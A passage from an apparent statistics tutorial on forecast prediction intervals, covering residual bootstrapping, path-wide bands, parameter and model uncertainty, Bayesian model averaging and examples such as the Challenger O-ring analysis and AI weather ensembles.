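Here the result will be close to 178 and 302, which the formula gave with far less work. But the same procedure works for a model with skewed shocks, changing volatility or nonlinear rules, and only the second of the five steps changes.

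Residual resampling, also called bootstrapping, replaces the normal distribution with the forecaster's own past errors. The residuals are the 25 yearly changes minus their average of 4. In step 2, the forecaster picks one residual at random and returns it to the pool. If the first two picks are +7 and −12, the path goes from 200 to 211 and then to 203. Chatfield explains that forecasters resample the residuals and not the observations because shuffling the observations would destroy their order, which matters, whereas the residuals should be close to independent.

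Resampling past residuals preserves any skew or heavy tails in them. This makes little difference in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook example of the Dow Jones index, where the 95% interval ten days ahead is 3,694 to 3,966 with normal errors and 3,687 to 3,961 with resampled ones. If a model covers several series, the forecaster must also preserve the links between them. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, an article in Victoria's Economic Bulletin, does this by drawing the residuals of all series from the same past date, so a bad quarter for one variable stays paired with what happened to the others in that quarter.

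The method cannot produce a one-year shock worse than the worst on record, which matters with only 25 residuals. Any faults in the fitted model also affect its intervals. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam in which bootstrapped intervals were "far too narrow", and suspects that practitioners tend not to report such results. This happens partly because residuals are smaller than true forecast errors. *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) therefore resamples "predictive" residuals, each computed from a model fitted without the observation being predicted.

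### Intervals for a whole path

Wolf and Wunderli show that the probability of a whole ten-year path staying inside its separate 95% intervals can be anything from 50% to 95%, depending on how misses in different years are related. If the misses were independent, it would be 60%.

In the drift example, about 81% of paths stay inside all ten yearly intervals. This figure follows from a result in medical statistics. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a 19% probability that researchers who test accumulating data ten times at the 5% level will find at least one "significant" difference when none exists. The same probability applies here because the accumulating data behave like a random walk, and each test checks whether the walk has left its 95% range. The share of paths that stay inside is higher than 60% because misses cluster, since a path that is too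 high in year six will probably still be too high in year seven. Paths that leave the intervals spend an average of 2.6 years outside.

One cautious remedy is to divide the 5% among the ten years and use a 99.5% interval for each. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the range for year ten becomes 151 to 329. Wolf and Wunderli consider such bands unnecessarily wide because the method ignores the clustering. The forecaster can get a narrower band from simulated paths. For each path, the forecaster finds the year in which it is furthest from the point forecast, measured in that year's standard deviations, and records that distance. The 95th percentile of these distances is the multiplier for the whole band. For the random walk it is about 2.56, which gives a range of 159 to 321 in year ten.

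Even this may be stricter than a user needs. A planner forecasting 24 months may not mind if one or two fall outside the band, and Wolf and Wunderli's method can produce a narrower band that allows for this. Wolf and Wunderli would use at least 1,000 simulated paths. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) applied the largest-distance idea to past forecast errors instead of simulated ones. Its bands were meant to contain 90% of 96-step paths and contained 88% to 90%.

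The yearly intervals alone don't determine any of these probabilities. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many patterns of dependence fit the same set of yearly distributions but imply different probabilities for the path. For instance, if sales in each of two years have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of their total is about 14 if the years are independent, 20 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they offset each other exactly. Estimating the probability of a total, or of crossing a limit at any time, therefore requires simulated paths or an explicit assumption about dependence. The paper also surveys recent time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many different series, and finds that two-thirds supplied only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each period.

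## Adding the error in the estimated parameters

The drift forecast of 240 uses the average of 25 past changes as if it were the true long-run rate. That average, 4, has a standard deviation of 2, and the ten-year forecast multiplies any error in it by ten.

Let c be the true rate and ĉ the estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, split the error of this forecast into two parts:

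yₙ₊ₕ − ŷₙ₊ₕ = h(c − ĉ) + (εₙ₊₁ + … + εₙ₊ₕ)

The first part is the parameter error, and the second is the random error from the previous section. With T past changes, ĉ has a variance of σ²/T, and multiplying it by h multiplies that variance by h². Only past shocks affect ĉ, and they are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add up to

hσ² + h²σ²/T = σ²h(1 + h/T)

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) derives the same formula. In the example, σ is 10, h is 10 and T is 25, so the variance rises from 1,000 to 1,400 and the standard deviation from 31.6 to 37.4. The 95% interval widens from 178–302 to about 167–313. With 100 past changes instead of 25, the variance would be 1,100 and the interval 175–305.

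The random part of the variance grows in proportion to the horizon, but the part due to parameter error grows with the square of the horizon. With a 25-year record, error in the estimated drift adds only 4% to the variance one year ahead but doubles it 25 years ahead.

Not all software includes the extra term. In a 2014 post on Hyndsight, Hyndman compared two functions from the same package for the statistical language R. Both fit a random walk with drift, but only one allowed for the error in the drift. He applied them to a simulated series of 50 values and forecast 40 periods ahead. By the formula, the extra term makes the last interval about 35% wider.

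The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which has a smaller effect. To allow for this, the forecaster replaces the normal multiplier of 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 25 changes, the multiplier is 2.06, which widens the ten-year interval to 163–317. With 100 changes, it is 1.98. The adjustment matters much only for very short records, such as one with five changes, where the multiplier is 2.78.

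### A fitted trend line

Instead of averaging past changes, a forecaster might fit a straight line to the series and extend it. The model behind this method assumes that each observation deviates from the line independently, so a shock this year has no effect on next year's value. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, give the exact prediction interval for an ordinary regression. For a line through n yearly observations, the variance of the forecast error is

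σ²[1 + 1/n + 12(h + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the deviations from the line. The 1 stands for the new deviation, 1/n for the error in the line's height at the middle of the record, and the last term for the error in the line's slope. An error in the slope tilts the line around that midpoint, so its effect grows with distance from the midpoint.

With 26 observations and a σ of 10, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 11.8 ten years ahead and 19.3 fifty years ahead. If the forecaster knew the line exactly, it would be 10 at every horizon.

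Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that when parameters are estimated, the variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon for both the random walk and the trend line. The choice between them still matters for distant forecasts. Clements and Hendry's formulas imply that, for shocks of the same size and a fixed record of T periods, the random walk's variance settles at T²/12 times the trend line's, or about 52 times for T = 25. If the record grows along with the horizon, however slowly, the ratio increases without limit.

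Both formulas are reliable only if the forecaster has chosen the right model. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% and fitted trend lines to them. The usual formula put the standard deviation of the estimated growth rate at 0.04 percentage points, but it was actually 0.51, about twelve times as large. When they instead fitted a random walk to data scattered around a trend line, the formula overstated the standard deviation tenfold.

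### When parameter error matters

Chatfield regards parameter error as a minor problem in most applications. Its effect on coverage is of order 1/n, so doubling the number of observations roughly halves it. He expects model uncertainty and outliers to have larger effects. He thinks parameter error could matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially in models with many parameters and at long horizons. Otherwise he considers it adequate to plug the estimates into the standard formula.

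The table uses the drift formula to check this advice. It gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that ignores the error in the estimated drift, assuming the model is right and σ is known.

| Past changes | 1 year ahead | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| 50 | 95% | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| 100 | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% |

In this model, 25 changes are plenty for a one-year forecast but 100 are too few for a fifty-year forecast, because coverage depends only on h/T, the ratio of the horizon to the length of the record. A forecaster would therefore do better to compare the horizon with the length of the record than to rely on a fixed minimum of 50 changes.

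In some models, parameter error stops growing as the horizon lengthens. The autoregression from the previous section returns to a fixed mean and has a long-run standard deviation of 16.7. If the forecaster estimates that mean from 25 observations, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 9. This raises the long-run standard deviation to about 19, where it stays because the forecast does not multiply the estimated mean by the horizon.

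In a regression with k coefficients and n observations, estimating the coefficients raises the variance of a forecast with typical inputs by a fraction of about k/n, compared with knowing them exactly. With 25 observations, the increase is about 4% for one coefficient and 40% for ten.

Snyder and colleagues tested this on a richer model, the additive Holt-Winters method, a form of exponential smoothing that tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. They generated artificial series from the method's own model, so the model was known to be correct, and compared plug-in intervals with those from a Bayesian simulation, described below, that also varies the parameters. The table shows average coverage for quarterly series as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100% would be perfect.

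| Quarterly observations | Plug-in | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68% | 89% |
| 36 | 83% | 91% |
| 72 | 92% | 95% |

With four years of data, the plug-in intervals missed far too often, and the simulation recovered about two-thirds of the lost coverage. With 72 observations, well above Chatfield's threshold, the plug-in intervals' coverage still averaged 92% of the nominal level. The median was 96%, so the intervals were nearly right for a typical series but much too narrow for some. Coverage for monthly series of 72 observations averaged slightly less, at 90%, and six years is a short record for estimating twelve seasonal effects.

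The horizon had a less regular effect on coverage than in the drift model. For quarterly series, plug-in coverage fell from 88% of the nominal level one quarter ahead to 78% after six quarters and then stayed there. For monthly series, it fell from 82% to 77% within four months, then recovered to 88% after two years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the drift formula on the costs of 53 technologies. They estimated the drift in the logarithm of each cost from five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as h + h²/T predicts, and shrank as expected when they used longer records of up to 16 changes. But when they assumed independent shocks, the formula gave mean squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. They attribute the gap to positive correlation between successive shocks.

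This partly supports Chatfield. Even with tiny samples, where parameter error was at its worst, correcting for it left a large error from a wrong assumption about the shocks. (Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the observed errors, so the final agreement in size is weaker evidence than the agreement in growth.)

Parameter error can still matter a good deal for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes up to 2013 and estimated a chance of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. If they had treated the drift as known, the same calculation would have given about 2%.

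### Errors that many forecasts share

Suppose a company forecasts next year's sales of 100 products with one estimated growth rate. Each product has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The error in the growth rate shifts every forecast by the same amount, which has a standard deviation of 4.

For a single product, the combined standard deviation is √(100 + 16), or 10.8, so a planner who ignores the shared error gets an interval only 7% too narrow. For the average of all 100 products, the random variance falls to 100/100 = 1, but the shared variance remains 16. The standard deviation is √17, or about 4.1, compared with 1 from random error alone. A 95% interval for total sales should be ±808, but a planner who ignores the shared error would get ±196.

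With 10,000 products, the standard deviation of the average would still be 4.0. Only a better estimate of the growth rate would reduce it. The company might not notice the problem from the individual errors, since the correlation between any two of them is only 0.14.

The same thing happens when a forecaster adds up several years of one series. If a planner uses the trend line fitted to 26 observations to forecast the total for the next ten years, the yearly deviations partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 31.6. An error in the line shifts all ten forecasts in much the same direction, and the resulting error in the total has a standard deviation of 51. The combined standard deviation is 60, almost twice that for random error alone. For the tenth year by itself, including the error in the line raised the standard deviation by only 18%.

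Shared estimates can affect the widths of intervals as well as their centres. Farmer and Lafond used one value, 0.63, for the parameter that controls the correlation between shocks, because their series were too short to estimate it separately for each technology. A weighted average of the individual estimates gave 0.25. At long horizons and with long records, using 0.63 makes every interval about 14% wider than using 0.25. If 0.63 is too high, the intervals for all 53 technologies are too wide, and if it is too low, they are all too narrow.

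### Correction formulas

For most models no exact formula exists, because the forecast is not a simple multiple of the estimate. An autoregression, for instance, raises its coefficient to the power h. If the true coefficient is 0.8 and the series is now 50 above its mean, the right ten-year forecast is about 5 above the mean. An estimate of 0.7 gives a forecast of about 1 above the mean, and an estimate of 0.9 gives about 17 above, so equal errors in the coefficient produce unequal errors in the forecast. Cooley and Parke (1987) point out that forecast errors can therefore be non-normal even when the shocks are normal.

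This problem does not arise one step ahead, where Helske and Nyblom found that the ordinary regression formula works well for autoregressions. With 30 observations and a target of 90%, coverage was 89.4% even with a coefficient of 0.9. For more general use, Hansen (2006), in *Interval Forecasts and Parameter Uncertainty*, moves each end of the interval by a proportion that depends on how precisely the forecaster has estimated that end. Snyder and colleagues tried a linear approximation, which treats changes in the forecast as proportional to small changes in the parameters. With 16 quarterly observations, it raised average coverage from 68% to 84% of nominal, most of the way to the Bayesian result.

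These formulas treat the latest observation in two inconsistent ways. In an autoregressive forecast, the forecaster multiplies the estimated coefficient by the latest observation, which is known and treated as fixed, but calculates the coefficient's error as if the whole record, including that observation, could have turned out differently. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2019), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, avoid this contradiction by estimating the parameters from an early part of the record and forecasting from a later part. In large samples, their intervals for the expected value coincide with the standard ones, so the usual practice is defensible there, but this result gives less support to forecasts based on 25 observations.

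### Bootstrapping with re-estimation

The bootstrap in the previous section resampled future shocks but kept the fitted parameters fixed. To include parameter error, the forecaster also has to recreate the estimation:

1. Generate an artificial past of 25 changes by adding randomly chosen residuals to the average change of 4.
2. Estimate the average change again from this artificial past. The result might be 2.7 or 5.1.
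3. Simulate one ten-year path from 200 as before, but with the new estimate.
4. Repeat all three steps thousands of times and read the interval off the final values.

The new estimates will have a standard deviation of about 2, so the interval will be close to the 167–313 that the formula gave. The same steps also work for models without a formula.

Re-estimation does not solve every small-sample problem. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* warns that coverage may still fall short and recommends the "predictive" residuals mentioned earlier. A short record also biases the estimates, which tends to make a persistent series look less persistent than it is. With 25 observations and a true coefficient of 0.8, the average estimate is only about 0.66, which would reduce the apparent long-run standard deviation from 16.7 to about 13. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals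 for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020) reviews several attempts to deal with this bias, including a 2001 method by Clements and Taylor that improved coverage by correcting the estimates.

An interval with the right coverage on average may still have the wrong coverage for the data in hand. In the drift example, the corrected 95% interval contains the outcome 98% of the time if the estimated drift is exactly right, 95% if it is off by 2, and 85% if it is off by 4. The forecaster cannot tell which case applies. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (Zhang and Politis, 2020) shows that in a linear model the standard residual bootstrap has about a 50% chance of producing an interval whose coverage, given the actual data, is below the nominal level. The paper also offers a modified bootstrap that lets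 the forecaster control this chance, which would suit a user who minds an interval that is too narrow more than one that is too wide.

### Drawing parameters from a posterior

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is known about the parameters before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Helske and Nyblom's procedure for autoregressions draws a value of σ from the posterior, draws a set of coefficients given that value, and calculates the distribution of the future value from them. Averaging these distributions over many draws gives the forecast distribution, and its quantiles give the interval.

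With a prior that favours no particular drift, this method gives an interval of 163 to 317 for the drift example, the same as the formula with Student's t. The results differ when the forecaster has other information. Suppose similar series suggest an average change of 2, with a standard deviation of 2. Combining this with the equally precise estimate of 4 gives a posterior mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If σ is treated as known, the ten-year forecast falls to 230, with an interval of 162 to 298.

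Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, show that priors with almost the same effect on the estimated parameters can lead to very different long-run predictions. With a short record, for example, it is hard to tell an autoregressive coefficient of 0.98 from one of 1.02. But if a series is now 10 above its reference level, the forecast for fifty years ahead is about 4 above that level with a coefficient of 0.98 and about 27 above with 1.02. A prior that rules out coefficients over 1 therefore excludes the higher forecast, even if the data do not.

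### Parameter error in AI weather models

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then apply that step repeatedly. Forecasters often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, to see how far the outcomes spread. In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble that separates parameter error from other sources of uncertainty. Their model, Pangu-Bayes, has a normal distribution for each of the network's weights instead of a single value. They drew eight sets of weights and ran each with six series of disturbances to the state of the atmosphere, which made 48 forecasts.

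This design splits the variance into two parts. The average variance among the six runs that share a set of weights measures the effect of the disturbances. The variance between the averages of the eight sets measures the effect of the weights. This second estimate is slightly too high, because the variance of an average of six runs still includes a sixth of the variance within a set. The model disturbs the atmosphere again at every six-hour step, so the first part combines errors in the starting state with random errors during the forecast.

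Hu and colleagues compared the two sources on 88 tropical cyclones from 2023. In 69 of them, the ensemble with varied atmospheric states predicted the track better than the one with varied weights for at least one starting time. In 58, the ensemble with varied weights predicted the intensity better at least once. These counts come from a lenient test, since one success per cyclone was enough. Among forecasts that showed both patterns, varying the state reduced the average position error by 29%, but varying the weights reduced intensity errors by only 2.5% on average. They caution that these are not typical effects, because they selected the forecasts for showing the patterns. In the same group, varying the weights usually produced a wider spread of tracks, although varying the state produced more accurate ones.

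Random weights can represent random error rather than parameter error. FGN, a model described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), draws new weights for every forecast at every time step to represent random error. To represent parameter error in the drift example, a forecaster draws the average change once per path, with a standard deviation of 2, which adds a standard deviation of 20 by year ten. Drawing it afresh each year would add only 6.3, because the errors partly cancel.

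Distributions over weights also increase the memory needed for training because they roughly double the number of parameters to learn, as *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) notes. They cover only part of the network's possible error. Hu and colleagues say that their distribution leaves out error from the design of the network, the choice of training data, physical processes that the model does not resolve, and future conditions unlike those in the training data.

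## Allowing for a wrong model

The ten-year interval of 167 to 313 in the drift example allows for chance and for an imprecise estimate, but it still assumes that the yearly changes have a constant long-run average, which the forecaster does not know to be true. People often try several models, keep the one that fits best, and calculate an interval as if they had known from the start that it was right. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, objects that the search shows that the forecaster was unsure. Chatfield calls it illogical to ignore that uncertainty afterwards.

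### Choosing and fitting on the same data

Searching among many candidate models makes the fit look better than it is, because some candidates match past data by chance. Suppose a forecaster tests 20 possible influences on sales, none of which has any effect, and keeps those that are significant at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one influence passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Any influence that passes will appear to explain past sales but will not help predict future ones. Chatfield reports that the statisticians Picard and Cook named this effect the optimism principle.

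Draper describes a simulation by J. L. Adams that measured the effect in regression. Adams generated data in which the inputs had no relation to the outcome, then applied 114 model-building strategies, which combined selecting inputs, transforming variables and deleting outliers in different ways. The p-value of the final fit, which is the probability of a fit at least that good by chance alone, should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that selected inputs by one of two standard procedures gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies gave averages well below 0.001. Draper found it disquieting that some of the worst strategies closely resembled textbook advice.

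Selecting a model does harm even when there are only two candidates. In the drift example, a simpler model sets the average change to zero and forecasts 200 for every future year. Many forecasters would include the drift only if its estimate differed significantly from zero. With a multiplier of 1.96, the estimate has to exceed 3.9, so the estimate of 4 is barely significant. The Student's t multiplier of 2.06 raises the threshold to 4.1, which narrowly excludes the drift and lowers the ten-year forecast from 240 to 200.

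Suppose the true average change is 2. In about 17% of possible histories the estimate passes the 3.9 test, and it then averages about 5, because only large overestimates pass. In the rest, the forecaster sets the drift to zero. Either way, the ten-year 95% interval contains the outcome only about 90% of the time, even when the forecaster corrects the drift model's interval for parameter error. A forecaster who always included the drift would get the full 95% coverage, so the loss comes entirely from using the data to choose the model.

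Testing the chosen model on held-out data helps, though Draper notes that short records, where the choice of model is most doubtful, may have too little data to split. Out-of-sample errors also do not always produce better forecast distributions than residuals. In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 14,407 monthly series, and residuals gave better results in 11 of 12 combinations of model and method. But the researchers first rescaled the residuals to match the model's own formula for the forecast error, which includes a correction for the number of parameters. Their score also measured the accuracy of the whole distribution, so it does not show whether a 95% interval had the right coverage.

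### Two plausible models with different intervals

Chatfield gives an example in which the choice of model mattered far more than parameter error. He compared two models of the same series. One was a second-order autoregression, or AR(2), in which each value depends on the previous two. It was stationary, meaning the series keeps returning to a fixed mean. The other was an ARIMA(1,1,0), in which each change depends on the previous change. It was non-stationary, meaning the level has no fixed mean to return to.

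Both models fitted the data plausibly, but the ARIMA intervals were much wider. The series rose sharply towards the end, perhaps unforeseeably, and the point forecasts were generally poor. Chatfield considers the wider intervals more realistic, although an analyst might have taken their width as a sign of failure. In the abstract of his 1993 article, Chatfield says the example shows the "overriding importance" of specifying the model carefully.

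It may seem odd that two models can agree about the past and disagree so much about the future. Some invented coefficients show how this happens. With values measured from the mean, let the two models be

AR(2): yₜ = 1.4yₜ₋₁ − 0.45yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

ARIMA(1,1,0): yₜ = 1.5yₜ₋₁ − 0.5yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

The ARIMA equation is another way of writing yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = 0.5(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + εₜ. The coefficients on past values sum to 1 in the ARIMA and to 0.95 in the AR(2), and a few dozen observations can seldom distinguish the two. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, the forecast errors have these standard deviations:

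| Periods ahead | AR(2) | ARIMA(1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 31 | 37 |
| 10 | 39 | 58 |
| 20 | 43 | 86 |

The two models' intervals are equally wide at first and then diverge, as they did for the autoregression and the random walk compared earlier. Twenty periods ahead, one model's interval is twice as wide as the other's.

### Variance within and between models

Draper's remedy is to keep several models, give each a weight, and mix their forecasts. Suppose model i has weight wᵢ and forecasts a mean of μᵢ with variance vᵢ. The weights sum to 1, and the mean of the mixture is μ = Σwᵢμᵢ.

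If model i is right, the expected squared distance of the outcome from μ is its variance around its own mean plus the squared distance between the two means, or vᵢ + (μᵢ − μ)². Averaging this over the models gives

total variance = Σwᵢvᵢ + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The total variance is therefore the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means. Draper suggests using this split for a "model uncertainty audit", which shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Treating one model as true sets the variance between means to zero.

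He applied the audit to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986 because a joint sealed with rubber O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the O-rings fail. The predicted launch temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used the data from those flights to estimate the probability that a joint's main O-ring would erode at 31°F. They considered alternatives but based their estimate on one model, a logistic curve linking temperature to the probability of erosion. Draper repeated the calculation with six models that gave these results:

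| Model | Mean estimate | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.023 | 29% |
| Probit curve | 0.85 | 0.033 | 30% |
| Logistic, plus leak-test pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 6% |
| Logistic, plus squared temperature | 0.54 | 0.204 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.5% |

The weighted mean is 0.88. The average variance within the models, which is parameter error, is 0.0338, and the variance between them, which is model error, is 0.0135. The total is 0.0473, more than twice the variance from the logistic curve alone. There is no random error because the unknown here is a probability rather than a future observation. Draper's 90% range for the probability runs from 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in the original analysis.

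The model with squared temperature has only 6% of the weight but contributes over 40% of the total variance, because its estimate is unusual and very imprecise. Dropping the models with low weights to simplify the calculation would have removed much of the uncertainty.

Except for the model with no temperature effect, the curves were almost identical over the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown. They separated only below that range, toward 31°F, so the logistic curve's good fit was not evidence against the others. In this case the extra uncertainty did not change the practical conclusion, because it made the true risk of catastrophic failure even more likely to exceed any acceptably small level.

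Sometimes a forecaster can extend a model without listing separate alternatives. In Draper's example, physicists accepted a new value for the speed of light every 20 years or so, and each new value was inconsistent with the stated uncertainty of the old one. Each experiment had its own bias, which repeating it could not reveal. Adding a bias term for each experiment, with a variance estimated from the disagreement between experiments, gives more realistic ranges.

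### The full budget for the drift example

The same split completes the calculation for the drift example, with equal weight on the model with drift and the one without. Ten years ahead, the drift model forecasts 240 with a variance of 1,400, of which 1,000 comes from random error and 400 from parameter error. The model without drift forecasts 200 with a variance of 1,000, all from random error, because it has no drift to estimate.

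The average variance within the models is 1,200, of which 1,000 is random error and 200 is parameter error. The mixture has a mean of 220. Each model's forecast is 20 away from that mean, so the variance between the models is 400. The total variance is 1,600, so the standard deviation is 40.

For any horizon h, the three parts are 100h, 2h² and 4h²:

| Years ahead | Random error | Parameter error | Model error | Total | Systematic share |
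|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 4 | 106 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 | 38% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 8,400 | 64% |

Systematic error becomes larger than random error in year 17. An interval that allowed only for random error would be about 3% too narrow one year ahead, 21% at ten years and 40% at thirty. The simple plug-in interval is therefore good enough for next year's forecast, but a planner looking thirty years ahead has more reason to worry about error in the model than about random error.

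The forecaster can obtain the interval by simulating half of the paths from each model and reading off the quantiles. At ten years the 95% interval is 146 to 302, only 6% wider than the drift model's interval of 167 to 313. Its centre is lower because the forecaster now allows for the possibility of no growth.

A cruder method takes the lowest and highest limits of the separate intervals, which here gives 138 to 313. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, a set of slides by the Free Range Statistics blogger, describes this as a conservative way to compensate for models whose own intervals are too narrow, and quotes a user's complaint that the results are "way too conservative". With these two models, the outer limits would contain about 97% of outcomes, so the excess coverage is small, but it can grow as a forecaster adds models that disagree more.

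The mixture has a larger variance than either model, but the models' variances of 1,400 and 1,000 are each correct only if that model is right. If both models are equally likely to be right, a forecast of 240 or 200 has an expected squared error of 1,600 + 20² = 2,000, while a forecast of 220 has an expected squared error of 1,600. Combining the models therefore improves the point forecast and measures its uncertainty more accurately. Draper notes that a combined forecast has less uncertainty than its inputs only if one assumes that all the inputs are unbiased.

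### Experiments that isolate the choice of model

Free Range Statistics simulated 10,000 series of 100 values from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process. To fit such a model, a forecaster must choose three numbers, called orders: how many past values to include, how many past shocks to include, and how many times to difference the series. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Free Range Statistics fitted models to the first 90 values of each series and forecast the last ten.

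When the software was given the correct orders, its 80% and 95% intervals contained only slightly too few outcomes. When it had to choose the orders, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with the horizon. The post suggests that choosing the wrong amount of differencing may be the main cause. This would fit Chatfield's example, where the two models also differed in their amount of differencing. The test was mild because the software always searched within the correct family of models and the process never changed.

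A wrong model can also make intervals too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared forecasting methods on simulated data from nine known processes. With 24 observations, intervals from classical methods, including automatically selected ARIMA and exponential smoothing models, covered too few outcomes on average. With 96 or more, average coverage reached or exceeded the nominal level, but partly because intervals that were too wide for some processes offset others that were too narrow. After a sudden change in one process, for instance, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes because the change had inflated the estimated variance. Across the tests, the coverage of automatic ARIMA intervals differed from the nominal level by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

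Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, asked which source of uncertainty matters most for the accuracy of point forecasts. For each of 4,004 real series from two forecasting competitions, they created 99 artificial versions by keeping the trend and seasonal pattern and resampling the irregular remainder in blocks. Software then chose a model for each version. For one monthly series, it chose 14 different forms of exponential smoothing across the 99 versions, and it chose the same form as for the original data in only 27 of them.

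The researchers then allowed for one source of uncertainty at a time. To isolate the choice of model, for example, they fitted each chosen form to the original data and averaged the forecasts, weighting each by how often the software had chosen its form. The table shows the average percentage error, calculated by dividing each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

| What the forecasts allowed for | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
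|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one model, one set of parameters | 13.90% | 14.71% |
| Variation in the data | 13.95% | 14.48% |
| Uncertain parameters | 13.76% | 14.45% |
| Uncertain choice of model | **13.65%** | **13.99%** |
| All three | 13.70% | 14.04% |

Allowing for the choice of model alone did slightly better than allowing for all three sources. Allowing for uncertain parameters gave smaller gains, and with ARIMA models it made forecasts worse on a second error measure. The largest improvement was about 2% for exponential smoothing and 5% for ARIMA. Averaging several models removes only some of the error from a wrong model and none of the random error, so these figures do not measure how much of the error came from a wrong model.

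Petropoulos and colleagues did not compare intervals, but Kolassa (2011) did, using exponential smoothing models on series from the same two competitions. Weighted combinations of these models had more accurate point forecasts and better interval coverage than a single selected model.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) separates sources of error in a simplified model of the atmosphere. The full system has eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. The forecasting models tracked only the slow variables and approximated the effect of the fast ones with a fitted formula, so the researchers knew exactly what each model left out. They took 300 starting states, disturbed each in 20 ways, and ran every disturbed state with 20 variations of the model.

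In one test, the researchers varied only the formula's coefficients, drawing them from a posterior distribution. This added almost no spread to the early forecasts, because they had enough data to estimate the coefficients very precisely. The forecasts were still overconfident, because varying the coefficients did not allow for error in the formula itself. The same slow state can occur with many different fast states, so no single formula can give the right effect every time, however precisely its coefficients are estimated. Adding random disturbances that persisted from one step to the next brought the spread much closer to the actual errors.

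Two other findings limit how far the drift example generalises. First, the variances from the starting states and the random disturbances did not add up to the total variance. In a chaotic system, the effect of a change in the model depends on the state it acts on, and this interaction soon became the largest part of the variance. Second, the disturbances affected how quickly the forecasts reached their eventual spread, which the system's natural range limits, but did not increase that spread. In the drift example, by contrast, the three parts add up exactly and grow without limit.

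### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are simple, but a forecaster may prefer to base the weights on the data. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is its posterior probability. This is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that model, averaged over its possible parameter values. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it gets a high weight only if it fits much better than a simple one.

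This average can be hard to calculate, so forecasters often approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If all the models start with equal probability, the logarithm of a model's weight is, apart from a constant, its maximum log-likelihood minus ½k ln n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Kolassa also used weights from Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which subtracts k instead of ½k ln n.

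In the drift example, including the drift raises the maximum log-likelihood by 1.93. The BIC penalty for one extra parameter is ½ ln 25 = 1.61, which leaves an advantage of 0.32. The odds in favour of drift are therefore e^0.32, or 1.4 to 1, and the drift model's weight is 58%. With the AIC penalty of 1, the weight is 72%. Draper keeps the term ½k ln(2π), which most versions of the BIC omit, because it improved the approximation in his examples. With that term, the BIC weight is 77%.

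Three standard formulas thus give quite different answers from the same 25 changes, but the effect on the interval is modest. The total ten-year variance stays between about 1,590 and 1,620, because a higher weight on drift adds parameter error while reducing the variance between models. The centre of the forecast moves more, from 223 to 231.

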